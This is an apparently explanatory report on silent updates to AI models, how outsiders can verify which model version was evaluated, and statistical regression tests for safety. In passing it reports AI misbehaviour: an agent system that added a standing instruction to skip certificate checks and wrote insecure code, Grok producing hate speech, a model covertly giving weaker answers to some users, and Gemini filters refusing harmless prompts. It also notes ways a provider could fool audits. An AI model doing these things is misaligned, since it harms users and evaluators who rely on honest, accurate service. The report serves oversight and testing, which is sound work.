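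These results show how far a side effect can spread, but not how often one happens in commercial updates. Betley and colleagues trained the model on deliberately bad examples, and the side effect appeared much less often on a larger set of questions that they had fixed in advance. Qi's experiment used more ordinary data, but a developer updating its own model would normally repeat some safety training and test the result.

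A harmful change can also persist through harmless later updates. Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites another agent's instructions and its own method for improving them. When the researchers planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks. A tester who compared each of those later versions only with the one before it would have found no change.

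### Serving infrastructure: three faults in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting erratic answers. Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

From August 5, Anthropic's router sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on August 31. The router tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while most got none. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

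The fault was rare on other companies' cloud services. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI that month would almost certainly have missed the fault, although the model had the same name.

On August 25, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some output from Anthropic's models. The models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made syntax errors in code. The problem affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

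The third fault was in the code that chooses each token (a word or part of a word). A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks from the most probable ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the server sometimes dropped the most probable token, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the steps could rank different tokens highest. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the code in a way they believed fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The number overflow in STRmix came back in much the same way.

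Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the company did not run them continuously on the live service. Even tests on the live service can miss a fault that affects few requests, because the average score barely changes. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly on a normal server and 40 per cent on a wrong one. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, the average falls by about 0.3 points. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. If 16 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, the average falls by 6.4 points, which the same test would probably detect.

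The company also had trouble interpreting complaints. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarked that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company reported two faults as fixed on September 9 but was still identifying affected models three days later, when it added Opus 3.

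Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the live service. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought this was the wrong emphasis and was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He was right about token selection, where engineers could have checked the approximate method against an exact one, much as STRmix's developers recalculated single steps. But the Claude fault appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so a unit test could have passed while the live service failed. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method.

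### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude returned the following spring. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude "has regressed to the point it cannot be trusted" with complex engineering, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). A week after that report, Anthropic confirmed problems in Claude Code and two related products. These products had got worse, as users had complained, but the underlying model had not. The API and the systems serving the models were unaffected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

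Anthropic found three causes. One was that on March 4 it had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays made the program appear frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly weaker results at medium, and many users disagreed with trading quality for speed. Anthropic had explained the change in a message inside the product, and reversed it on April 7.

On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. A bug made it do so on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made earlier decisions. The change passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, because the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments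 also made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

On April 16, with the launch of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to keep its text short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes this prompt.

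### System prompts: Grok in 2025

Changes to a system prompt can also affect safety directly. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one user had asked about a baseball player's statistics, and that the behavior lasted a few hours.

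xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or publish the wording. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" in a reply on X, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt history is not evidence of what happened. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor the answers around the clock.

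Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code behind Grok on the night of July 7 had brought back old instructions. xAI tested the instructions separately and identified the lines responsible. Those lines instructed Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, this led Grok to produce more of it. The update was live for 16 hours.

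The May safeguards were meant to stop someone from editing the prompt without permission, but in July the harmful lines arrived through a code update. A published prompt is useful only if it is the complete text the model receives. Testing the live system would have been better protection. A handful of ordinary questions might have been enough in May, but in July testers would have needed to include hostile threads, because the instructions did the most harm when other users' posts were already extreme.

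System prompts can also fix a regression, though perhaps only for some users. In tests before the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, Anthropic found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat service, largely dealt with the problem. Customers who use the model through the API write their own prompts, so they would not get this fix automatically.

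### Hidden safeguards and stricter filters

Fable 5 also caused a dispute over a hidden safeguard. Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from using the model to build frontier language models. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would answer such requests less effectively, and this would "not be visible to the user". The methods included rewriting the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and applying small sets of additional trained weights. Two people using the same snapshot could therefore have received answers from models with different effective weights.

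Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. At that rate, someone sending 1,000 typical requests would have had about a one-in-four chance of triggering it at least once, and would not have been told if they did. Someone testing the model's ability to do AI research would have triggered the safeguard far more often and could have badly underestimated that ability.

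Anthropic argued that the safeguard avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. It now sends such requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. In the API, it refuses them by default and gives a reason. The original restriction was part of a launch rather than an update, and it does not meet Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update because Anthropic had described it in a public document. But the description was one paragraph in 319 pages, and a person who received a weakened answer had no way to tell that the restriction was the cause.

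Even visible safeguards can change an evaluation result. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, with some safeguards removed for selected partners. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent. In about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard blocked the request and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

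The evidence about Google's Gemini in August 2026 is much weaker because it consists of user reports. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on an unsigned blog, collected complaints that the Gemini app had begun to block harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. Users linked this to an app version released around August 26, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The app's rating in Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

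The falling rating suggests many users were unhappy, but it does not show what Google changed. Some developers reported similar blocking in AI Studio, a separate Google service, which would point to a change on Google's servers rather than in the app. The blog cites one user's 26 tests as evidence that the filters still let explicit images through, but dates them to August 9 in one place and September 9 in another. If the earlier date is right, the tests came before the update and cannot show its effect. Running a fixed set of harmless and forbidden requests before and after August 26 would have answered most of these questions.

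### The cases compared

Where a developer did not name a test that would have caught the fault, the table gives the simplest one that fits the description.

| Case | What changed | Announced? | Test that would probably have caught it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward signals in training | No | A sycophancy evaluation | About 5 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | No, and unauthorised | Ordinary questions put to the live system | A few hours |
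| Grok, July 2025 | Code that brought back old instructions | Only afterwards | Replies to hostile threads, using the complete prompt | 16 hours |
| Claude, August 2025: misrouting | Routing and traffic balancing | Only afterwards | Continuous evaluation of the live service | About 30 days |
| Claude, August 2025: corrupted output | Server setting | Only afterwards | A check for unexpected characters | 3 to 8 days |
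| Claude, August 2025: token selection | Code that chooses tokens | Only afterwards | Comparison with an exact calculation, under live conditions | About 10 days on Haiku 3.5, longer on Opus 3 |
| Claude Code, March 2026: less reasoning | Default setting | Yes, in the product | Internal tests had already shown a small loss | 34 days |
| Claude Code, March 2026: lost reasoning | Handling of old sessions | Only afterwards | A long task resumed after an hour's break | 15 days |
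| Claude Code, April 2026: short answers | System prompt | Only afterwards | A broader set of coding evaluations | 4 days |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden limits on some requests | In the system card, but not to the user affected | The same AI research tasks with and without the safeguard | About 2 days |
| Gemini, August 2026 (user reports) | Safety filters, according to users | Only general release notes | Fixed sets of harmless and forbidden requests | Unknown |

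## Can outsiders check which version of an AI model was evaluated?

Most of what the public knows about the failures in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok comes from the companies that make them. To check independently whether a safety evaluation still applies, an outsider would need a verifiable link between the model that was tested and the model the company is serving. Such a link is called a chain of custody, the term police use for the record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has changed, but it is much harder for them to confirm that it is the model in the safety report.

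### What the companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall looked for this link in their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One rater answered 29 questions about these companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. Seven hosting services, such as Amazon Bedrock and Together AI, were scored on four separate questions. A zero means the rater found no public evidence, so a company may keep better records in private.

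| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a name that fixes one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 of 9 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
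| Lets an outsider trace a served answer back to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

(For changes in behaviour, the number of companies is four in the paper's text but three in its scores.) None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

The total scores are a poor guide to traceability. OpenAI has the most points, 23 out of 37, and Cohere has the highest percentage because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Neither names the snapshot it evaluated. Anthropic comes closest to doing so, stating in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the worst case is sensible, but these figures may not describe the model customers use.

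The zero in the last row depends on a strict reading of the question. The question in the scoring guide is whether an outsider can use public information to match the model in the API to a published safety evaluation. Opus 4.7 arguably passes, because it has a fixed identifier and its card covers the released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit because nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the identifier are the ones Anthropic tested. This standard is demanding but reasonable for a chain of custody, because outsiders have to take the company's word for the name in an API response.

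### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for models named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which of them produced the scores. If an auditor tests that snapshot and finds that it refuses fewer dangerous requests than the card reports, OpenAI may have changed the model, tested a different snapshot, or measured refusals differently. If the card named the snapshot, the auditor could at least rule out a mix-up between versions.

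Abraham and Bucknall see another gap in OpenAI's usage policies, which apply to the whole service instead of a particular snapshot. This seems less important because a usage policy sets out what customers may do, and an auditor can measure a model's refusals without it.

The model behind the alias deepseek-chat could change during a test. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records upgrades on September 22 and 29, 2025, so an evaluation that ran from September 20 to 30 would have tested three models under one name. In April 2026, DeepSeek switched the alias again, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the alias in July.

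The name deepseek-v4-flash includes a version number, but it has referred to three different models. It first referred to a preview model, then from July 31 to a retrained one. Since September 10 it has referred to V4.1 Flash, because DeepSeek retired the older model and redirected the name. The scorecard's finding that all nine companies use versioned names is therefore weak reassurance. DeepSeek announced these changes, so a reader can use the log to work out which model a name referred to on a given day, but this identifies the evaluated model only if the evaluator recorded the test dates.

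### What a content hash can fix

A content hash identifies a file more reliably than an ordinary name because it is calculated from the file itself. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and the same file always gives the same string. Changing one bit gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

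The hosting service Replicate identifies each version of a model by a 64-character string, which Abraham and Bucknall describe as a content hash. An evaluator can print the string in a report so that readers can later request that version. An altered model would have a different hash, so Replicate cannot move the string to it as it could move an alias.

According to Replicate's *Official models*, customers call more than 100 of its most prominent models by name alone, without these strings, and the company keeps those models updated to the latest version. The owner of a model can also delete old versions. More fundamentally, a customer who only sends requests cannot calculate the hash of the files on the server. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator could verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the evaluated one, but this requires either inspecting the files or trusting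 Replicate to serve the version it names.

A hash also covers only the data it was computed from. Suppose an evaluator records the hash of a model's weights and finds that the complete system, including a safety classifier, blocks 98 per cent of dangerous requests. If the provider then loosens the classifier, more of those requests get through, but the hash of the weights stays the same. A new system prompt would also leave the hash unchanged. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not, so the same weights come with different protection depending on where a customer buys access. In November 2026 DeepSeek added an optional check that screens requests and answers, so two customers of the same service can now have different safeguards.

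A provider could publish separate hashes of the weights, the system prompt, each classifier and the settings. A hash doesn't reveal a file's contents, so the prompt could stay private. If a text is short, though, outsiders could guess the wording and check their guesses against the hash, so the provider should add some random data before hashing. The hashes would not cover live search results or tools run by other companies, which change without the provider doing anything.

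Special hardware could provide the missing proof that the server is running the files behind the hash. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can issue a signed statement of the code and data loaded into it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without this protection. The protection reduced tokens per second by about 15 per cent for a single request, but by only 3 per cent when 64 requests ran at once, which is closer to how a commercial service works. The slowdown may differ for a much larger model spread across many chips. The provider would have to take part and publish hashes to compare with the signed statement, and users would be trusting the chipmaker instead of the provider.

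### Comparing answers with a reference

Without the provider's help, an outsider can still compare a service's answers with those of a model whose identity is known. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the basic method:

1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several answers to each from a trusted reference. For a model with public weights, the auditor can run a copy.
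2. Send the same prompts to the live service, with the same settings, and collect the same number of answers.
3. Measure how much the answers resemble one another within each set and between the two sets.
4. Mix the two sets, divide them at random and measure again, many times over. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of the random ones, the two sets probably come from different distributions.

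For the third step, the version that worked best counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the difference is:

D = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the live set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

Suppose two reference answers match at 10 positions on average, and so do two live answers. If a reference answer and a live answer also match at 10, D is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. If they match at only 7, D is 10 + 10 − 14 = 6. The random divisions in step four show how often chance alone would produce a D of 6.

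Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The test detected the typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models (each endpoint is one model as offered by one provider), at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that did not fit Meta's published weights at either precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Together AI's passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

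The main obstacle to using this method on safety evaluations is that it needs a reference. Outsiders have no copy of a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude, so they can only compare its answers today with its answers on an earlier date. That can show that the model has changed since then, but not that the earlier model was the one described in the system card. Evaluators could save a few hundred answers to harmless prompts while they test a model and publish them with the results. Anyone could then compare the live service with the model the evaluators used.

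### Cheaper tests and ways to defeat them

Cai and colleagues examined what happens when a provider has a reason to hide a substitution. They trained text classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of an 8-bit version of the same model, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. On smaller models, model equality testing detected 8-bit versions less than 20 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues reported a far higher figure, although theirs also covered other alterations, such as watermarks. When a provider sent only a fifth of requests to the 8-bit version of a larger model, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

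Checking the version is much easier when the provider shares more information. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a single letter, "x", ask for one token in reply and record these values. The values vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over several requests. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints they reached through the marketplace OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

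A later method, described by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text a model returns. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses, to zero. The model should then give the same first token every time, but when two tokens are almost tied, tiny numerical differences can change which one it chooses. Even a small change to the weights usually separates the two tokens enough that the model always chooses the same one.

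The auditor finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Later checks send five of these prompts, again three times each. If an unchanged model picks each of two tokens half the time, its three answers to a prompt will match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

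The two papers give these costs for checking one model every hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The last column is the probability that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The papers used different sets of altered models, so each new method can be compared only with the older one tested alongside it.

| Paper | Method | Cost per year | Score |
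|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Model equality testing | $146 | 0.67 |
| 2025 | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| 2026 | Model equality testing at zero temperature | $67 | 0.88 |
| 2026 | Border inputs | $2.20 | 0.90 |

Both teams also monitored commercial services. Using log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints over more than four months, none at OpenAI's 19. They reported only large, sudden shifts, so OpenAI may have made smaller changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details. The border-input study found 8 lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The other seven had no such confirmation,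 so they too are best treated as suspected changes.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method failed on two endpoints at Amazon Bedrock because the service hides the model's reasoning, which includes the first token. Providers can also block such tests, deliberately or not. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring requests for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output. This made one-token checks impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

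### What an alarm does and does not mean

None of these tests measures harm. One of the 37 suspected changes, at a provider called Chutes, altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a trivial change in how the service converts tokens into text. Even a large statistical difference may have little effect on how well a model works. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on a coding test, the distance between two sets of answers accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

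An audit can also flag a provider that is serving the model it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperature, default system prompt and serving software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares the service with a single reference set-up may mistake any of these choices for a substituted model. *KBF* (2026) tries to avoid this by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and comparing its most probable answers, which such settings change far less often. This is useful for identifying a model but less so for evaluating safety, because a new system prompt may affect safety a great deal even if the model is the same.

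For a safety evaluator, missing a real change is more serious than raising a false alarm. A test that uses a prompt like "x" would not detect that a provider had switched off a classifier for questions about weapons, because the prompt does not trigger that classifier. An auditor with only one account would probably also have missed the start of Anthropic's misrouting fault in August 2025. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) adds that most tests based on text alone return only a yes or no, and that the auditor cannot know beforehand how many requests a reliable answer will take.

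A clean result is therefore limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of 17 unofficial resellers of model access, notes that a close enough imitation could pass its tests, so passing does not prove that a model is genuine. The cheap tests are most useful as an alarm. They can run every hour, and if they detect a change, an evaluator has a reason to repeat the far more expensive safety tests.

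### Contracts and the proposed safe harbour

Outsiders who can run these tests may still lack permission to do so. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it directly, prohibiting use of the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit building competing products, and a company could try to apply that clause to benchmarking. Together AI, which passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests, also bans benchmarking in its current terms.

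The paper's example of enforcement is Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025. According to press reports that Abraham and Bucknall cite, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. The clauses may still discourage researchers, who can't know in advance how a company will interpret the wording and could lose access in the middle of a study.

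Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. It would be safer to require notice only after the tester has collected the answers, because a provider that knew about a test beforehand could make sure the tester got the genuine model. A ban on commercial aims could also exclude useful people like Nathaniel Adams, who worked for a forensic consulting firm and found the dropped-locus function in New York's DNA software. A safe harbour would remove only a legal risk and would not oblige providers to return log probabilities or name the snapshot they evaluated.

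### The case against full disclosure

Providers have some good reasons not to publish everything. Attackers could use the full text of a system prompt or the threshold of a classifier to look for gaps. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that revealing log probabilities is also risky, because researchers have used them to work out the internal dimensions of closed models and part of their final layer. Cai and colleagues report that several providers removed or restricted a related feature after such work. Companies can also argue that competitors would copy what they disclose, as the makers of DNA software argued about source code.

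These objections apply much more to revealing what a system contains than to revealing which version was evaluated. Naming the evaluated snapshot in a system card wouldn't help an attacker or a competitor. Publishing hashes of the system prompt and classifiers would show that something had changed without showing how. A dated list of changes carries a small risk, because attackers could use it to decide when to retry methods that had stopped working, but they can also find that out by trying.

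The frequency of changes is a harder problem. Nebius told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes on a regular basis, and a large service may adjust its routing or software many times a week. If it announced every adjustment, customers would soon stop reading the announcements and could miss the one that affected safety. Providers could keep a complete log for those who need it and send notices only about significant changes, which requires a rule for deciding what is significant. (The scorecard's authors propose one with three kinds of trigger.)

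Disclosing details privately to a regulator would address most worries about secrecy. Governments and companies are already moving that way, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). The report, which tracks 13 organisations, argues that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust. A regulator with access to the servers could check far more than outsiders could by testing the model, including the classifiers and the system prompt. But unless the regulator published its findings, a hospital or software company relying on a published safety evaluation would still not know whether it described the model they were using.

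## How can testing show that a new version is no less safe?

An evaluator who is alerted that a model has changed still has to find out whether it has become less safe. This means giving both versions the same requests and comparing the results, as crime laboratories do with stored DNA data in regression testing. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the evaluator needs a definite rule for how much disagreement to accept.

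An invented example shows how such a rule works. An evaluator tests the old and new versions of a model on 1,000 harmful requests, such as one for help with a weapon. The old version complies with 20 and the new version with 25. The developer must decide whether to release the new version.

### The same requests for both versions

The evaluator starts with a fixed set of requests that covers the product's main uses and includes past failures, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends. The tests run automatically whenever the model, prompt templates, search ranking or underlying documents change. They check for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal, and ignore differences in wording, since a new version will nearly always phrase a refusal differently.

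In ordinary software, the changed lines of code help engineers choose which tests to repeat. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one organisation's AI agent, notes that a change to an agent does not show which test questions it is likely to affect. The evaluator therefore has to run the whole set, or a sample chosen without regard to the change, even though running only the affected questions would cost less.

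Both versions must answer every request, and the comparison should include only requests with a score for both. Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, learned this by accident while testing a safety wrapper, a set of instructions and filters placed around a model. Their software rejected an update because the rate of unsafe answers seemed to have risen from one in 90 to one in 89. The rate was higher only because a platform error had lost a result. When they later corrected the instructions for the AI judge that scored the answers, they had to judge every condition again because the old and new scores were not comparable.

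With complete pairs, the evaluator can fill in this table:

| | New version refuses | New version complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 970 | 10 |
| Old version complies | 5 | 15 |

The compliance rate rose from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent, but 15 requests, or 1.5 per cent, were flips, meaning that their outcome differed between the two versions. Five went in the safe direction and ten in the dangerous one. If ten had gone each way, the totals would have matched exactly, much as the false inclusions did in the retest of New York's FST software.

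Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose reporting this share of changed outcomes for every update, as a drift statistic:

D = Pr[g(x) ≠ g′(x)]

Here x is a request, and g and g′ are the types of outcome that the old and new versions produce, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. In the example D is 1.5 per cent. Some flips are improvements, so a value above zero is not in itself a failure, but the evaluator needs to read the requests that flipped. The statistic misses changes within a type of outcome. If both versions comply with a request but the new one gives a much more useful recipe, D does not change, so evaluators also need to score the content. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not indicate what value is normal.

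### Several answers to each request

A flip may be due to chance. If a model complies with a request half the time, two runs of the same version will give different results half the time. The evaluator should therefore also run the old version twice and count the flips between those runs. If there were 12 in 1,000, the 15 flips between versions would be little more than the usual variation.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how often a single run is misleading. The study put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two versions of Meta's Llama model, ten times each, and counted a question as reliably changed if the share of correct answers moved by clearly more than the estimated measurement error. It then compared these results with a single run of each version at temperature zero. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these had no reliable change. They also missed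 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

Cacioli concludes that three answers per question are enough for good reliability. That may be true of the question set as a whole, because the models were consistently right or consistently wrong on most questions, but it is less reassuring for questions they got right only some of the time. The study used the same estimate of measurement error for every question, about 0.085 for the difference between the Llama versions. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference in accuracy between two sets of ten answers has a standard deviation of about 0.22 from chance alone. Some of the 425 changes are therefore probably noise, although Cacioli reports finding more changes when estimating error separately by question difficulty.

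The evaluator also has to decide how to combine several answers to a request into one result. Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over three runs, which is reasonable for measuring typical behaviour but can hide occasional dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with a certain request one time in ten. A majority of three answers will be dangerous less than 3 per cent of the time, so the request will nearly always count as refused, but an attacker who asks ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding. For the 1,000 requests in the example, the evaluator collects five answers per request from each version, 10,000 in all, and counts a version as complying with a request if any of its five answers gives dangerous help.

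### A margin fixed in advance

The usual test for paired results like these is McNemar's. It ignores the 985 requests with the same outcome in both versions and looks only at the flips. If the versions were equally safe, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates how often 15 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 5:

p = 2 × Pr(5 or fewer heads in 15 tosses) ≈ 0.30

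A split this uneven would happen about 30 per cent of the time by chance, so the evaluator has not shown that the new version is worse. The result does not show that the two are equally safe either. A small enough test will almost never find a significant difference, even when the new version is less safe, so a developer could pass by testing less.

A change that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a large drop in safety, as results from Khan and colleagues show. When they added an evolved version of their wrapper to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the unsafe rate on attack prompts rose from 8.0 to 13.3 per cent. Four responses went from unsafe to safe and ten went from safe to unsafe, which gives a p-value of 0.18. The rates imply about 113 attack prompts, and with that many the result is compatible with a true rise of almost 11 points. The researchers rightly did not treat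 the rise as harmless, since it appeared on every benchmark of harmful requests.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the evaluator fixes a margin, the largest worsening that would be acceptable, and the new version passes only if the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point. Let b be the number of requests only the old version complied with, c the number only the new one did, and n the total. A standard approximation for the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the worsening is:

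(c − b)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

With b = 5, c = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.005 + 0.0064, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the new version does not meet the margin. Using the same requests for both versions lowered the bound. Two separate sets of 1,000 requests with the same compliance rates would have given a bound of about 1.6 points.

The evaluator now has one test that failed to show harm and another that failed to show acceptable safety. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing AI agents, deals with such cases by allowing three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. A suitable rule for the example would be:

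1. Pass the new version if the upper bound on the worsening is below 1 point.
2. Fail it if the lower bound is above 1 point.
3. Otherwise call the result inconclusive, keep the old version in service and collect more evidence.

The lower bound in the example is about −0.1 points, so the result is inconclusive. If the same rates held in a larger test, about 1,620 requests would bring the upper bound down to 1 point. But the evaluator should not keep adding requests until the version passes, because each extra look at the results makes it more likely that a less safe version will pass by chance. Sequential tests, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents, set stopping rules that account for repeated looks.

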